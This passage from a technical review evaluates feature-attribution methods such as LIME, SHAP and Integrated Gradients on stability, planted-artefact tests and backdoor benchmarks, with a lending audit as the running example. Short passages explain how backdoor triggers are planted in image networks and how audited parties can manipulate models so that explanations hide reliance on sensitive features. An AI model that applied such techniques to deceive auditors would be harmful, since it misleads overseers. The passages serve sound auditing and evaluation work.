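On complete maps, PatternLocal was barely better than LIME and worse than an edge detector. Its top regions were closest to the lesions, but 83% of the attribution in them fell outside the lesions. For Integrated Gradients, that share was much lower on average, though it varied greatly from scan to scan. The paper's conclusion that PatternLocal consistently outperforms existing methods on both benchmarks is therefore too strong. PatternLocal and LIME did poorly partly because they scored whole regions of the scan, which do not follow the outlines of the lesions.

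An auditor would also struggle to reproduce the good results. Gjølbye and colleagues tried 200 settings for each tunable method, including the width of the neighbourhood, and kept the ones that came closest to the answer key on a separate set of images. A real audit has no answer key to tune against. PatternLocal also needs representative training data, which a lender or hospital may refuse to share, and it works best when each feature means the same thing in every example, as in aligned brain scans.

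### What the noisy cases add

The suppressor model x₁ − x₂ is a weighted sum, the easiest scenario in XAI-Units, and the common methods calculate its scores correctly. Adding the shared noise tests the conclusion that an auditor draws from those scores, which a noise-free case cannot do. It also exposes methods with the opposite fault, such as Pattern, which looks ideal against an answer key based on association but gives a score of zero to a feature that the model subtracts on every input. A tester should build this model by hand, so that its weights are certain, and mark the results against both answer keys separately.

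When a dataset has many irrelevant features, their tiny scores can add up to most of the attribution, a problem that ten-feature tests can easily miss. Testers should report both the feature ranking and the share of attribution given to irrelevant features, and compare them with how much the trained model actually depends on those features.

Correlated backgrounds are most useful for finding methods that do no better than an edge detector, provided that the signal strength stays fixed and the image contains an irrelevant object with equally sharp edges. Label noise and weak signals are less useful on their own because they mainly make the model worse. They are still worth including at two or three levels, to check whether a method's scores fall only as much as the model's accuracy or drop sharply while the model is still accurate.

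## How stable are attributions when inputs, settings or random seeds change?

An attribution method is robust here only in the sense that its scores stay nearly the same when something changes that should not matter. An auditor who explains a refused loan on Monday and again on Tuesday wants the same reasons both times. The scores may differ because the application changed slightly, the auditor chose other settings, the method draws random samples, or the lender retrained the model in between.

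### Measuring a change

Write φ(x) for the list of scores at the input x, and compare x with other inputs x′ that lie within some small distance r of it. Two common measures are

largest change = max ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖

Lipschitz estimate = max ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

where ‖ ‖ is ordinary straight-line distance. If the ratio never exceeds some number K for any pair of inputs, K is a Lipschitz bound, and moving the input by δ cannot move the scores by more than Kδ.

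Suppose a bank lends the smaller of two amounts, x₁, which the applicant's income supports, and x₂, which the applicant's house secures, both in units of €100,000. Anna has (1.00, 1.01) and Ben has (1.01, 1.00), so each can borrow €100,000. Their inputs are √(0.01² + 0.01²) ≈ 0.014 apart. With a reference input of zero, Integrated Gradients gives Anna the scores (1, 0) and Ben the scores (0, 1), which are √2 ≈ 1.41 apart, or 100 times the distance between their inputs. This ratio grows without limit as each applicant's two amounts get closer, so the scores have no Lipschitz bound, which would be a fixed limit on the ratio.

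The Shapley values are (½, ½) for both applicants, so the change is 0. For any applicant, each Shapley value is half the loan. If the smaller amount rises by δ, both scores rise by δ/2, which moves the list of scores by δ/√2 ≈ 0.71δ. No other change of the same size moves the list further, so 0.71 is a Lipschitz bound for the Shapley values.

Testers usually try a few random inputs near x, which can miss the worst case. For an applicant with amounts (1.00, 1.50), no step of 0.1 makes the two amounts equal, so Integrated Gradients would look stable.

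A small distance between scores can also hide a change in the ranking. If two features score 0.050 and 0.049 in one run and 0.049 and 0.050 in the next, the distance is 0.0014, but a letter to the applicant would name a different main reason. Testers therefore also compare the top features. To calculate the top-k Jaccard distance, they divide the number of features that appear in both top-k lists by the number that appear in either, then subtract the result from 1. Two top-three lists with two features in common have a distance of 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. For more than two runs, *BayLIME* (2020) uses Kendall's W, which is 0 when the rankings show no agreement and 1 when they are identical.

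### Stable and useless

A method that always returns the same scores is perfectly stable, so *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) compares stability only among methods that meet some minimum condition. One such condition is that a feature's score must lie between its smallest and largest effect on the output.

An attribution should also change when the basis for the model's output changes. Anna's income limits her loan, while Ben's house limits his. Integrated Gradients correctly identifies what each of them should improve to borrow more. The Shapley values for income and house are equal in both cases, and would still be equal for somebody with (1, 3), so they don't show which one to improve. Integrated Gradients is therefore more useful for this question, even though it has no Lipschitz bound.

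Lin and colleagues show the opposite problem, in which scores change too little when the model changes. They trained a network to predict the quality of white wines, then replaced its weights with random ones, as in the scrambling test of Adebayo and colleagues. The new scores from Shapley values, occlusion and LIME had a correlation of about zero with the old ones, but the correlation was still around 0.5 for Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, probably because both methods multiply by the input.

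A stability test therefore needs one pair of cases where the model reaches its output in the same way and another pair where it does so differently. A hand-built model can supply both. In the loan example, the same limit should bind at (1, 3) and (1.01, 3), and the other limit should bind at (3, 1).

### How far a small change in the input can move the scores

Lin and colleagues study removal-based methods, which remove features, record the model's output for different sets of remaining features, and combine those outputs into scores. Occlusion, Shapley values, RISE and LIME are examples.

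Suppose the model itself has a Lipschitz bound L, so that moving the input by δ never changes the output by more than Lδ. A Shapley value averages differences between pairs of outputs. If absent features take fixed values or values from random rows of data, each of these outputs changes by at most Lδ, so the score changes by at most 2Lδ. For a list of d scores, this gives

‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ 2√d · L · ‖x − x′‖

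The same bound holds for occlusion, and the bound for RISE is half as large. For LIME, the factor depends on the settings. In the loan example, L is 1 and d is 2, so the bound is 2.83, four times the true value of 0.71. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are often far too cautious, and L is hard to calculate for a realistic network. An auditor can't do much with the number itself, but the formula helps show what matters, which is mostly how smooth the model is.

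A developer can make a network smoother with weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training. On the wine data, Lin and colleagues trained networks with weight decay from 0 to 0.01 and then moved the test inputs by distances from 0.1 to 2. At every distance, the Shapley values changed less as weight decay increased. Accuracy barely fell on this dataset, although large weight decay values did reduce it in a bigger image network. An auditor has to test the model as supplied, so only the developer can use this remedy.

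Some methods, such as observational SHAP, fill in absent features from what is expected given the present ones. This replaces L with L + 2BM, where B is the largest possible size of the output and M measures how fast the expected values change as the present features change. If income and debt are strongly correlated, a slightly higher income also changes the expected debt, and both changes can move the scores. For independent features, M is 0.

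Gradient-based attributions are stable only if the gradient changes slowly as the input changes, and a smooth output does not guarantee this. A network's gradient can easily jump, as the gradient of ReLU(x − 100) does at x = 100.

Words can't be changed by small numerical amounts, so *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026), which proposes an attribution method for language models, adds noise to the numbers that represent each word. It separately checks whether words keep their rank when a sentence changes from active to passive. *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026) reports the effect of rewording on a different kind of tool, one that locates the parts of a conversation responsible for a language model's unsafe behaviour. Paraphrasing every user message lowered the tool's F1 for finding the right messages from 61.9% to 46.9%, but lowered its F1 for finding the right passages only from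 91.4% to 88.0%. Because these scores compare the tool's output with labelled evidence, they show that the results got worse, whereas a stability measure would show only that they changed.

### Reference inputs and background data

In AttributionLab, Integrated Gradients passed or failed depending on the reference input, and the way software divided the image into regions had a similar effect on LIME. Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021) compared reference inputs for tabular data in *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*. They ran KernelSHAP, DeepSHAP, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients on five datasets with 11 to 561 features, replaced the top-scoring features with random noise, and measured how much the model's F1 score fell. No reference was best in every case. References drawn uniformly from each feature's range, or taken from the most distant example in the data, often did no better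 than a random one. The test is a perturbation metric and has the weaknesses of all such metrics, so the results are better evidence that the reference matters than of which one to use.

SHAP usually compares each input with many background rows from the training data instead of one reference. Suppose a feature of a linear model has weight w and standard deviation s. If the software draws K rows at random, the feature's background average is off by about s/√K, and its score by about w·s/√K. A typical score is around w·s, so the error is about 10% of that with 100 rows and 2.5% with 1,600. Two features whose scores differ by less than this will often swap ranks when the software draws new rows.

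Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured how much KernelSHAP's attributions change when the background rows are redrawn. They used a transformer for tabular data and Give Me Some Credit, a public dataset for predicting serious late payment from ten features. For each of 9,000 applicants, they explained the same model's prediction five times, drawing new background rows each time. Two runs differed in their top three features 49% of the time with 100 background rows, as in many official SHAP examples, and 19% of the time with 1,600.

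A popular shortcut is to summarise the training data with K-Means, which groups similar rows and keeps one representative per group. The resulting scores hardly vary from run to run. But Hwang and colleagues compared them with scores based on the whole training set, for a decision tree on the same credit data, and found that the top three features differed in 89% of cases. With randomly chosen rows, they differed in only 6%. The K-Means scores are not exactly wrong, since changing the background data changes what the scores measure, but an auditor who chose K-Means for its stability would consistently measure something they did not intend to.

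### Running the same method twice

LIME makes randomly altered copies of the input, so two runs can disagree even when the model, input and settings are the same. Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, ran it 20 times on one patient from a breast cancer dataset, with 1,000 copies per run. Pairs of runs agreed on the top feature 61% of the time. The same two features always took the first two places, so only their order varied, which is fairly harmless. The 61% is consistent with one feature coming first in 15 runs and the other in 5. On a sepsis model with 600 inputs (25 measurements over 24 hours), pairs of runs agreed on the top feature only 37% of the time for one patient and 31% for another.

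Their remedy is to test whether the leading feature is clearly ahead of the runner-up, and to make more copies if it is not. Let z be the lead divided by its standard error. If a run with n copies gives z and the test requires 1.645 (for 95% confidence), the method needs about

n′ = n · (1.645 / z)²

copies. A lead of one standard error after 1,000 copies thus calls for about 2,700. With up to 100,000 copies, the runs on both sepsis patients always agreed on the top feature. If two features are exactly equal, no number of copies will separate them, and the honest result is a tie. More copies also only bring LIME closer to its own long-run answer, which may still be unfaithful.

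Hwang and colleagues ran the corresponding test for KernelSHAP on several datasets. The table shows the share of run pairs that disagreed, with the same type of transformer and 100 random background rows.

| Dataset | Features | Different top feature | Different top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 16 | 4.4% | 28% |
| Diabetes | 8 | 5.9% | 30% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10 | 42.9% | 49% |
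| Arrhythmia | 278 | 36.0% | 78–84% |

The range for Arrhythmia also covers a second network and another way of choosing rows. On Give Me Some Credit, the software tried every possible set of the ten features, so the disagreement must come from the background rows. Only 6.7% of the people in that dataset had serious payment problems. Hwang and colleagues suggest that many applicants have small scores that are close together, so small fluctuations reorder them. If so, much of the 42.9% concerns applicants about whom there is little to explain. An auditor should measure stability on the decisions that need explaining, which for a lender are mainly refusals.

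Attributions for refusals can be unstable too. The model gave one German Credit applicant a 94% probability of being a bad risk, yet no two of the five SHAP runs had the same top three features. The score for the amount of credit ranged from 0.018 to 0.088, and its rank from first to sixth. This applicant was unusual in having no feature that made the top three in at least four of the five runs, as the median applicant in the dataset had three. But an auditor who ran SHAP only once could not have known that this applicant's attributions were less stable than the median applicant's.

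Repeating the runs for a sample of decisions takes little computing time. A single run over all 9,000 applicants took Hwang and colleagues about 24 hours on one graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds per applicant. At that rate, five runs for 100 refused applicants would take less than an hour and a half. The straight-line distance between scores alone would have revealed almost no instability, because practically no pair of runs exceeded the level that Hwang and colleagues took as a sign of it.

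### Retraining the model

Lin and colleagues also bound how much Shapley values can change when the model changes. If two models' outputs never differ by more than ε on any possible input, each Shapley value differs by at most 2ε. For example, if compressing a model changes no probability by more than 0.01, no score changes by more than 0.02. A change of that size could reorder the German Credit applicant's reasons, since the median scores of the first two features were 0.055 and 0.050.

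Retrained models that agree on realistic inputs often differ much more on unusual ones. Lin and colleagues simulated two identical features and built one model that used only the first and another that used only the second. The two models always gave the same output on realistic data. Their Shapley values were nearly the same with conditional removal but could be very different with fixed or random replacement values. The differing values are correct for an auditor who wants to know which feature each model uses, and conditional removal hides that difference.

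Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when the random seed used in training determines which of two features the model relies on more. Suppose that some seeds produce a model that relies more on income, and others produce one that relies more on the debt-to-income ratio. A faithful ranking has to put income first for one model and second for the other. A stable ranking has to be the same for both, and a complete ranking can't declare a tie.

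They report instability of this kind in 68% of 77 public datasets, and think the true share is probably higher because their survey had limited statistical power. They recommend averaging SHAP scores over at least 25 retrained models and reporting features as tied if they still can't be separated. If the average gap between two features is Δ and varies by σ from model to model, separating them takes about 2.71 · σ²/Δ² models, where 2.71 is the square of the 1.645 in the LIME formula. That is 11 models when Δ is half of σ, and 271 when Δ is a tenth of σ.

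Caraker and colleagues conclude that SHAP-based audits for indirect discrimination are "provably unreliable" when features are correlated. This is too strong for an audit of one deployed model. If the lender's model relies on income, a faithful attribution should show that, regardless of what a model trained with another seed would rely on. The average over 25 models describes the training procedure, which is the right thing to study if the lender retrains every month or if a researcher wants to draw conclusions about borrowers in general.

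Broader claims, such as which group of features matters most, tend to hold up better after retraining. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* compared four retrained versions of each of its route-planning networks. Pairs of versions agreed on the most important location only about half the time, because many locations had similar scores. They agreed on the most important group of features in 95–99% of cases for one design and in about 63% for the least consistent designs. For images, *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) reports stable results for whole regions, although single attribution maps can vary with the seed.

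An auditor still has to find out whether a change comes from the model or the method. Hwang and colleagues varied the training seed and the explainer's sampling seed separately. They found that retraining usually caused more disagreement on the smaller datasets, while the explainer's sampling caused more on the larger ones. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) applies several attribution methods to each of ten copies of a language model, fine-tuned with different seeds. If a preference for certain words came only from the model, every method would show it on the same copy, so any difference between methods on one copy must come from the methods.

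### When the audited party controls the model

The stability measures in this section don't protect auditors against deliberate deception, because a misleading attribution can be the same in every run. Researchers whom Lin and colleagues cite have modified models so that LIME and SHAP no longer showed the models' reliance on sensitive features, and others have made neural networks produce gradient-based attributions of their choice.

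If a lender supplies the explanations, the auditor should treat them as the lender's own account and recompute them. The auditor should also choose the method, the reference or background data and the number of runs before seeing any results, since someone who can pick from many runs can submit the most favourable one.

If the lender supplies the model, the auditor needs to confirm that it makes the real decisions before recomputing the attributions. Even then, a score near zero for race should not clear the model if the lender had a motive and the opportunity to hide race's influence. A high score is more informative because a lender has little reason to fake one, though the feature could still be a suppressor variable. Lin and colleagues also cite a finding that conditional removal can reveal some hidden features. This method may credit features the model does not use, so the auditor should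 follow up such a result before accusing anyone, for instance by comparing the lender's past decisions for similar applicants from different groups.

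## Can the methods find a planted artefact in realistic images and text?

A network that counts coloured pixels is very different from one that reads X-rays, so testers can get closer to a real audit by adding an artefact, such as a watermark, to ordinary photographs or texts and training a normal network on them. They no longer know everything the network does, but with some care they can still be sure that it relies on the artefact. The care is needed because a network that can recognise the objects in the photographs may not need the watermark.

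### Forcing a network to use the cue

Yilun Zhou and colleagues, in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, solve this problem by reassigning labels. Suppose a tester has photographs of two similar birds, common terns and Forster's terns. The tester then takes three steps:

1. Keep each photograph's label with probability r, and otherwise switch it to the other species.
2. Add the cue according to the new label, for instance a watermark on every photograph now labelled "common tern" and on no others.
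3. Train a network on these photographs and measure its accuracy on new ones prepared in the same way.

After the first step, you can tell only the original label from the bird in the picture. A network that ignores the watermark can therefore do no better than always predict the original species, which is right with probability r, or always predict the other one, which is right with probability 1 − r. Its expected accuracy can't exceed max(r, 1 − r), which is 80% if r is 0.8 and 50% if r is 0.5. A network that clearly exceeds this limit must be using the watermark.

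A network that ignored the watermark could also beat the limit by luck, so the test set has to be large enough to make this unlikely. With 200 test images, such a network would practically never reach 95% at r = 0.5, but at r = 0.9 the best one would reach it about once in 120 attempts.

The tester also has to decide which pixels count as correct. Suppose the watermark is at the top of the picture for one species and at the bottom for the other. The network might use only the top edge and predict the second species whenever the watermark is missing there. An attribution that highlights the top edge is then correct even when it contains no watermark. The correct region must therefore include every place where the watermark could have been. If the tester places the watermark at random inside a rectangle, the correct region is the whole rectangle.

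Without these precautions, the answer key can be wrong. An earlier benchmark gave dogs and birds fixed backgrounds and counted only the background as a correct attribution. Zhou and colleagues found that a network trained on those images was highly accurate when shown only the background and also when shown only the animal. Cutting the animal out doesn't fully solve this, because the hole keeps the animal's shape.

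### A hundred bird classifiers

For their main experiment, Zhou and colleagues collected photographs of easily confused bird species and used 1,000 per species for training. They defined five manipulations: a blur around the edges of the picture, a darker centre, a colour shift in a vertical stripe, random noise in a stripe, and a watermark. They then trained 100 networks, each on a random pair of species and a random manipulation. They set r = 0.5 so that only the manipulation was informative about the label. Seventy per cent of the networks were more than 95% accurate.

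For those networks, nearly all the attribution should fall inside the correct region. None of the five methods (the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% of its attribution in regions that covered 40% of the image, compared with the 40% expected from random scores. On average, a pixel inside the region got about 3.3 times as much attribution as one outside. However, SHAP's success depended strongly on the type of manipulation.

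Some of the missing 31% may not be error, since the bird may still affect the output a little. Zhou and colleagues reply that a network with 95% accuracy can be distracted in at most 5% of cases. That bound limits how often the bird changes the decision, but not how much it affects the network's confidence. The differences between manipulations are therefore more informative than the distance from 100%.

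Zhou and colleagues think the methods struggled to show the absence of a watermark because the network checks for the watermark and defaults to the other class if it detects none. LIME's altered copies of an image can easily hide a watermark but will hardly ever create one. An auditor who looked only at images without the mark could therefore misunderstand why the network rejected them.

The methods were also poor at tracking changes in the network. As accuracy rose during training, the network had to rely more on the cue, but only SHAP on watermarks showed a consistent increase. SHAP also gave larger watermarks more of its attribution, although the networks relied on the small ones too. This makes it less useful to an auditor, who can already find large watermarks by eye.

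In a further experiment with 120 networks, Zhou and colleagues varied r from 0.5 to 1, so that the bird could also be informative. They divided the credit between the correct region and the rest of the image using Shapley values, with accuracy as the payoff. For a perfect network, accuracy is ½ with neither part, 1 with the region alone or with both parts, and at most r with only the rest. If it is exactly r, then

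region: ½ · (1 − ½) + ½ · (1 − r) = ¾ − r/2

rest: ½ · (r − ½) + ½ · (1 − 1) = r/2 − ¼

The two add up to ½, so the region's share is 1.5 − r, or 70% when r is 0.8. If the rest of the image is less useful than that, the region's share is higher. As r rose, SHAP's attribution to watermarks fell as expected, but its attribution to the other manipulations did not. The formula is a weak standard near r = 1 because it measures the information in the data rather than what the network uses. It gives the region at least half the credit even if the network ignores the cue and recognises the bird.

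### Articles in beer reviews

Zhou and colleagues applied the same idea to text. They took 12,000 beer reviews, labelled them at random as positive or negative, and replaced every article with "the" in the positive ones and with "a" in the negative ones. They first tested attention weights, which set how much each word counts in a weighted average in some language networks. The weights add up to 1, and people often read them as attributions.

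The network was over 97% accurate, so it must have used the articles. Yet they received only 8.6% of the attention, little more than their 7.9% share of the words. This may be because the network reads the whole review in both directions before it assigns the attention weights, so its representation of "beer" may already contain information about the "the" in front of it. The weights may still be useful to the network, but they would not lead an auditor to the articles.

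In a second test, only the articles in one half of each review were informative. When Zhou and colleagues retrained the networks ten more times, the patterns of attention varied widely, and the uninformative articles sometimes got more than their share of the attention.

Rationale models did better. They have one part that selects words and another that makes a prediction from those words alone. In the first test, nearly all of them selected articles almost perfectly. In the second, they still selected almost only articles, but some chose uninformative ones and missed informative ones. This design guarantees that the prediction depends only on the selected words, but some of those words may not affect it.

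### When nobody tells the auditor what to look for

In all these experiments, the tester knew where the cue was. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (ICLR 2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues studied what happens when the auditor doesn't know. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in one class. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag marked children who had not reached puberty.

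They checked directly whether each network relied on the cue, instead of reassigning labels. They added the tag to images that lacked it and that the network did not assign to the tagged class, then counted how many switched to that class. If more than 85% switched, they treated the network as relying on the tag. A "normal" network had to stay below 10% for every class and every cue.

They then measured how closely each attribution map resembled an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. They call a similarity of 0.2 to 0.4 weak, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. For images with the tag, the table shows the similarity first for networks that relied on the tag and then for normal networks.

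| Method | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

Guided backpropagation looks best on the first number in each pair, but the second number matters too, because a method can highlight a visible tag even when the network doesn't rely on it. On dog breeds, Integrated Gradients scored 0.79 when the network relied on the tag and 0.77 when it didn't, and the plain gradient scored higher for the normal network. An auditor with a single dog classifier could not tell from either method's map whether the tag mattered.

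Some attribution to the tag may be correct even for a normal network, since an unfamiliar tag can change the network's confidence without changing its decision. But an auditor needs to know whether the network uses the tag as a shortcut, and can't learn this from a method that gives nearly the same results whether or not it does.

To imitate an auditor who doesn't know about the tag, Adebayo and colleagues compared the two networks' maps on images without it. They conclude that the methods gave no sign of the problem, but their numbers don't quite establish this. For every method except guided backpropagation, the similarity on hand X-rays was between 0.35 and 0.39, which they would call weak, so the maps did differ. However, an auditor has no normal copy of the network to compare with, and two normal networks trained with different seeds might differ just as much. The conclusion is probably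 right, but comparing two normal networks would have made it more convincing.

The blurred background was harder still. The methods struggled to indicate it even on images that contained it.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of them had trained a machine learning model. When the classifier relied on a planted cue, people who saw only its predictions gave a median of 4. Those who saw SmoothGrad maps gave a median of 3, whether or not the researchers had told them about possible cues. The maps made people more hesitant, but not enough to reject the classifier.

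Only one group rejected it, with a median of 2. They knew about the possible cues and used a different kind of tool, TCAV, which measures how strongly a network responds to a concept the user has named. People who did not know about the cues gave a median of 3 even with TCAV. Naming the concept was useful, but an auditor can only name an artefact they already suspect.

### Do the maps follow the network or the picture?

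A watermark is easy to see, so a method might highlight it only because it stands out. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this with 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. Their watermark was a translucent logo with some text at the top of the picture, and they trained networks in three settings. In the first, 80% of dogs and 20% of cats had the watermark, so it helped to tell them apart. In the second, half of each had it, so it didn't help. In the third, no training image had it.

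The networks in the first setting used the watermark. They rated a random dog as more dog-like than a random cat 92% of the time on similar images, but 79% of the time when the watermark was equally common on dogs and cats. Networks from the second setting did so about 89% of the time on every test set.

Clark and colleagues then added the watermark to every test image. They divided the average attribution of the watermark pixels by the average for all pixels in the image, so a value of 2 means that watermark pixels got twice the image average. The table gives the results for cats.

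| Method | Useful clue in training | Useless in training | Absent in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| LRP, ε version | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP, αβ version | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |
| Edge detector (no network) | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 |

Without the watermark, the same pixels got values of about 1. The watermark's presence therefore mattered much more than whether the network had learned to use it as a clue. In the first two settings, its presence explained 61–70% of the variation in this ratio for the five methods, while the training setting explained only 2–3%. The training setting's share would be somewhat higher without the unmarked images, where the setting makes hardly any difference, but the averages in the table also show that the watermark's presence had the larger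 effect. For Integrated Gradients, the edge detector's 1.79 lies between the values for networks that used the clue and those that had no reason to.

The researchers then reversed the colour encoding, so that bright pixels had low values and dark pixels high ones. The pictures contained the same information and the networks were about as accurate as before. But Gradient SHAP and the ε version of LRP now gave the watermark less attribution than they gave the same area without it, and so did Integrated Gradients in the first two settings. This is probably partly because the default reference input is zero, which means black in the usual encoding but white in the reversed one, so a bright watermark is now close to the reference. Deconvolution and the αβ version of LRP highlighted the watermark under both encodings, which suggests that they respond more to its edges.

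The experiment does not fully support Clark and colleagues' conclusion that attributions mainly reflect how much a structure stands out, largely independently of the network. Networks trained without the watermark became slightly less accurate on images that contained it, so it affected their output and some attribution to it was correct. Networks from the second setting may have used the watermark as a suppressor, subtracting it from the fur underneath.

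The researchers also took the absolute value of every score, which discards its direction. If the watermark is a clue, it should consistently push the output towards "dog", whereas the effects of a useless watermark should partly cancel out across pictures. Adding up the signed scores over the watermark might therefore separate the two cases much better, and this would be easy to check with the existing networks. The study also used only one type of network and the methods' default settings.

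Even so, the result is a problem for the usual kind of audit. An auditor who sees a watermark highlighted on a heatmap tends to conclude that the network has learned a shortcut, and here the watermark would have been highlighted in all three settings. The result also casts doubt on benchmarks with conspicuous artefacts. In the bird experiment, the watermark was always the correct region to highlight, so a method could do well by highlighting anything with sharp edges. A fair test needs a second network that is given images with the same watermark but gains no accuracy from using it.

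### Backdoors and useless instructions

A network has a backdoor if it responds to a hidden trigger, like the trigger word in XAI-Units. To create one in an image network, an attacker adds the trigger to some training images and changes their labels to a chosen class. *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) introduces BackX, a test built from such networks. Its triggers include partly transparent watermarks and patterns that are invisible to people and differ from image to image.

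BackX avoids the unnatural images that ordinary deletion tests produce, because the tester has the original of every image with a trigger. The tester can restore only the highest-scoring pixels from the original and check whether the network predicts the correct class again. The partly restored image differs from the original by no more than the trigger.

This still doesn't show that a method found the whole trigger. If the trigger works only when it is complete, restoring the original content in any small part of it is enough to disable it. Yang and colleagues left the largest images out of the test with invisible triggers because even random scores could undo the trigger in those images. They therefore also measured what share of the watermark each method found.

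Yang and colleagues tested nine methods on small photographs, traffic signs and larger photographs. Methods that score single pixels, such as SmoothGrad and variants of Integrated Gradients, usually found the watermark better than Grad-CAM, which produces a coarse map. Making the watermark more visible did not generally make it easier to locate. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because a network can learn an obvious one without changing its weights much. In the bird experiment, by contrast, SHAP did better on larger watermarks. But BackX left out SHAP and LIME as too slow and unreliable, so its results don't cover two of the methods that auditors are most likely to use.

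A tester can also plant something that should get no credit. Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks*, using requests that asked language models to write or summarise code. Their method, FeatureSHAP, divides a request into meaningful parts, such as the task and each requirement, and estimates a Shapley value for each part by leaving out combinations of parts. They inserted irrelevant parts and kept only the cases where the model's output stayed the same. FeatureSHAP gave these parts negligible scores and did better than random scoring or a language model that guessed the attributions.

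The test is easier for methods that work by removal. Vitale and colleagues selected cases in which adding the irrelevant part to the full request did not change the output, so removing it changes nothing either, and occlusion would give it exactly zero in every case. Shapley values also depend on what happens when other parts are missing, but with d parts, the irrelevant part is added last in one of every d orders and contributes zero there. The test is useful for catching methods that spread credit over everything. A method that gave every part zero would also pass, so testers should pair the test with a sentence that does change the output.

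### Known or unknown, local or diffuse

An auditor who already suspects a particular artefact, such as a watermark, doesn't need an attribution method. They can add the watermark to some images, remove it from others and count how many predictions change. Adebayo and colleagues did this to establish which networks relied on the tag, and it gave a clearer answer than any of the maps. Testing a method on a known, local artefact is still worthwhile because it takes little effort and a method that fails is unlikely to manage anything harder. But passing shows only that the method can detect reliance on an artefact that the auditor could test better by editing the inputs.

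Testing for an audit must include unknown artefacts, because finding them is the main reason to look at attributions. For a fair test, the people reading the maps must not know whether the tester planted an artefact or what it is, and at least some of the images must contain it.

The test also needs networks whose inputs contain the artefact but that don't rely on it, because false alarms can outnumber correct detections. Suppose 10 of 100 networks use a shortcut, and an auditor flags 8 of them but also 45 of the 90 that don't. Only 8 of the 53 flagged networks, or 15%, use a shortcut.

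Diffuse artefacts, such as blur or brightness, affect large parts of an image. They are a realistic danger when data come from several places. Adebayo and colleagues cite a hip-fracture detection network that relied on scanner type. Heatmaps are badly suited to revealing such artefacts because, even if one correctly highlighted a blurred background, the auditor would probably suspect the scenery rather than the blur.

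Clark and colleagues gave the methods a better chance of detecting the artefact by storing each pixel's lightness as a separate input. They darkened half of the animal pictures and brightened half of the vehicle pictures, and the networks learned to use the difference. For every method except deconvolution, the attribution to lightness still depended mainly on how bright the test image was, whether or not lightness had been a clue in training. Deconvolution attributed slightly more to lightness in altered images, but only when lightness had been a clue.

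An audit of images from several hospitals therefore needs to test a diffuse artefact as well as a local one. Zhou and colleagues recommend a dry run, in which developers test their planned methods on networks trained so that they are guaranteed to use known features. An auditor could do this with the hospitals' own images, planting a tag in one run and a slight blur in another. If the method misses the blur, the auditor can still blur and brighten the test images and see whether the real model's predictions change.

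## Does a good result on simple tests carry over to other data and models?

A bank might choose an attribution method to audit its loan model because the method passed a set of simple tests. Methods fit for the audit should pass these tests, but unfit methods may pass too. The more often unfit methods pass, the less a pass should reassure the bank.

### What a pass is worth

The following numbers are invented. Suppose 30 of every 100 attribution methods are fit for the bank's audit, and 95% of the fit methods and 60% of the unfit ones pass the tests. On average, 28.5 fit methods and 42 unfit ones pass, so the chance that a method which passed is fit is

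28.5 / (28.5 + 42) ≈ 40%

The methods that fail include 1.5 fit ones and 28 unfit ones, so a method that failed has a 1.5 / 29.5 ≈ 5% chance of being fit. A failure therefore nearly rules a method out, but a pass raises its chance of being fit only from 30% to 40%.

The bank gains most from tests that few unfit methods pass. If only 10% of unfit methods passed, a method that passed would have an 80% chance of being fit. If 60% of unfit methods passed, that chance would be only 42%, even if every fit method passed. Adding a second test with the original test's pass rates would raise the chance from 40% to 52% if the two tests make independent errors. It would stay at 40% if the same methods pass both, perhaps because both tests use weighted sums.

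To replace the invented numbers, researchers would first need to define "fit", for instance as correctly naming the main reason for a refusal in 90% of cases. They would also need realistic models for which they know the right answer, and a broad sample of methods that includes bad ones. They could then run every method on both the simple tests and the realistic task and count the passes. The sample would have to be large, because if 24 of 40 unfit methods passed, the true pass rate for unfit methods could be anywhere from about 45% to 75%. The chance that a method that passes is fit would then be between 35% and 48%.

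No published study appears to have made this count. Existing studies mostly check whether the methods that rank highest in one setting also rank highest in another. Rankings are a rough substitute, because the best of several methods may still be unfit, and two fit methods can swap places without harming an audit.

### Five methods on synthetic and real tables

Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, compared five attribution methods on three synthetic tasks and two real datasets. One of the five, AGOP-IxG, is Katakam's own. It works like gradient times input but first passes the gradient through a filter. If gᵢ is the gradient for training example i, the filter is

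M = (1/n) · Σ gᵢ gᵢᵀ

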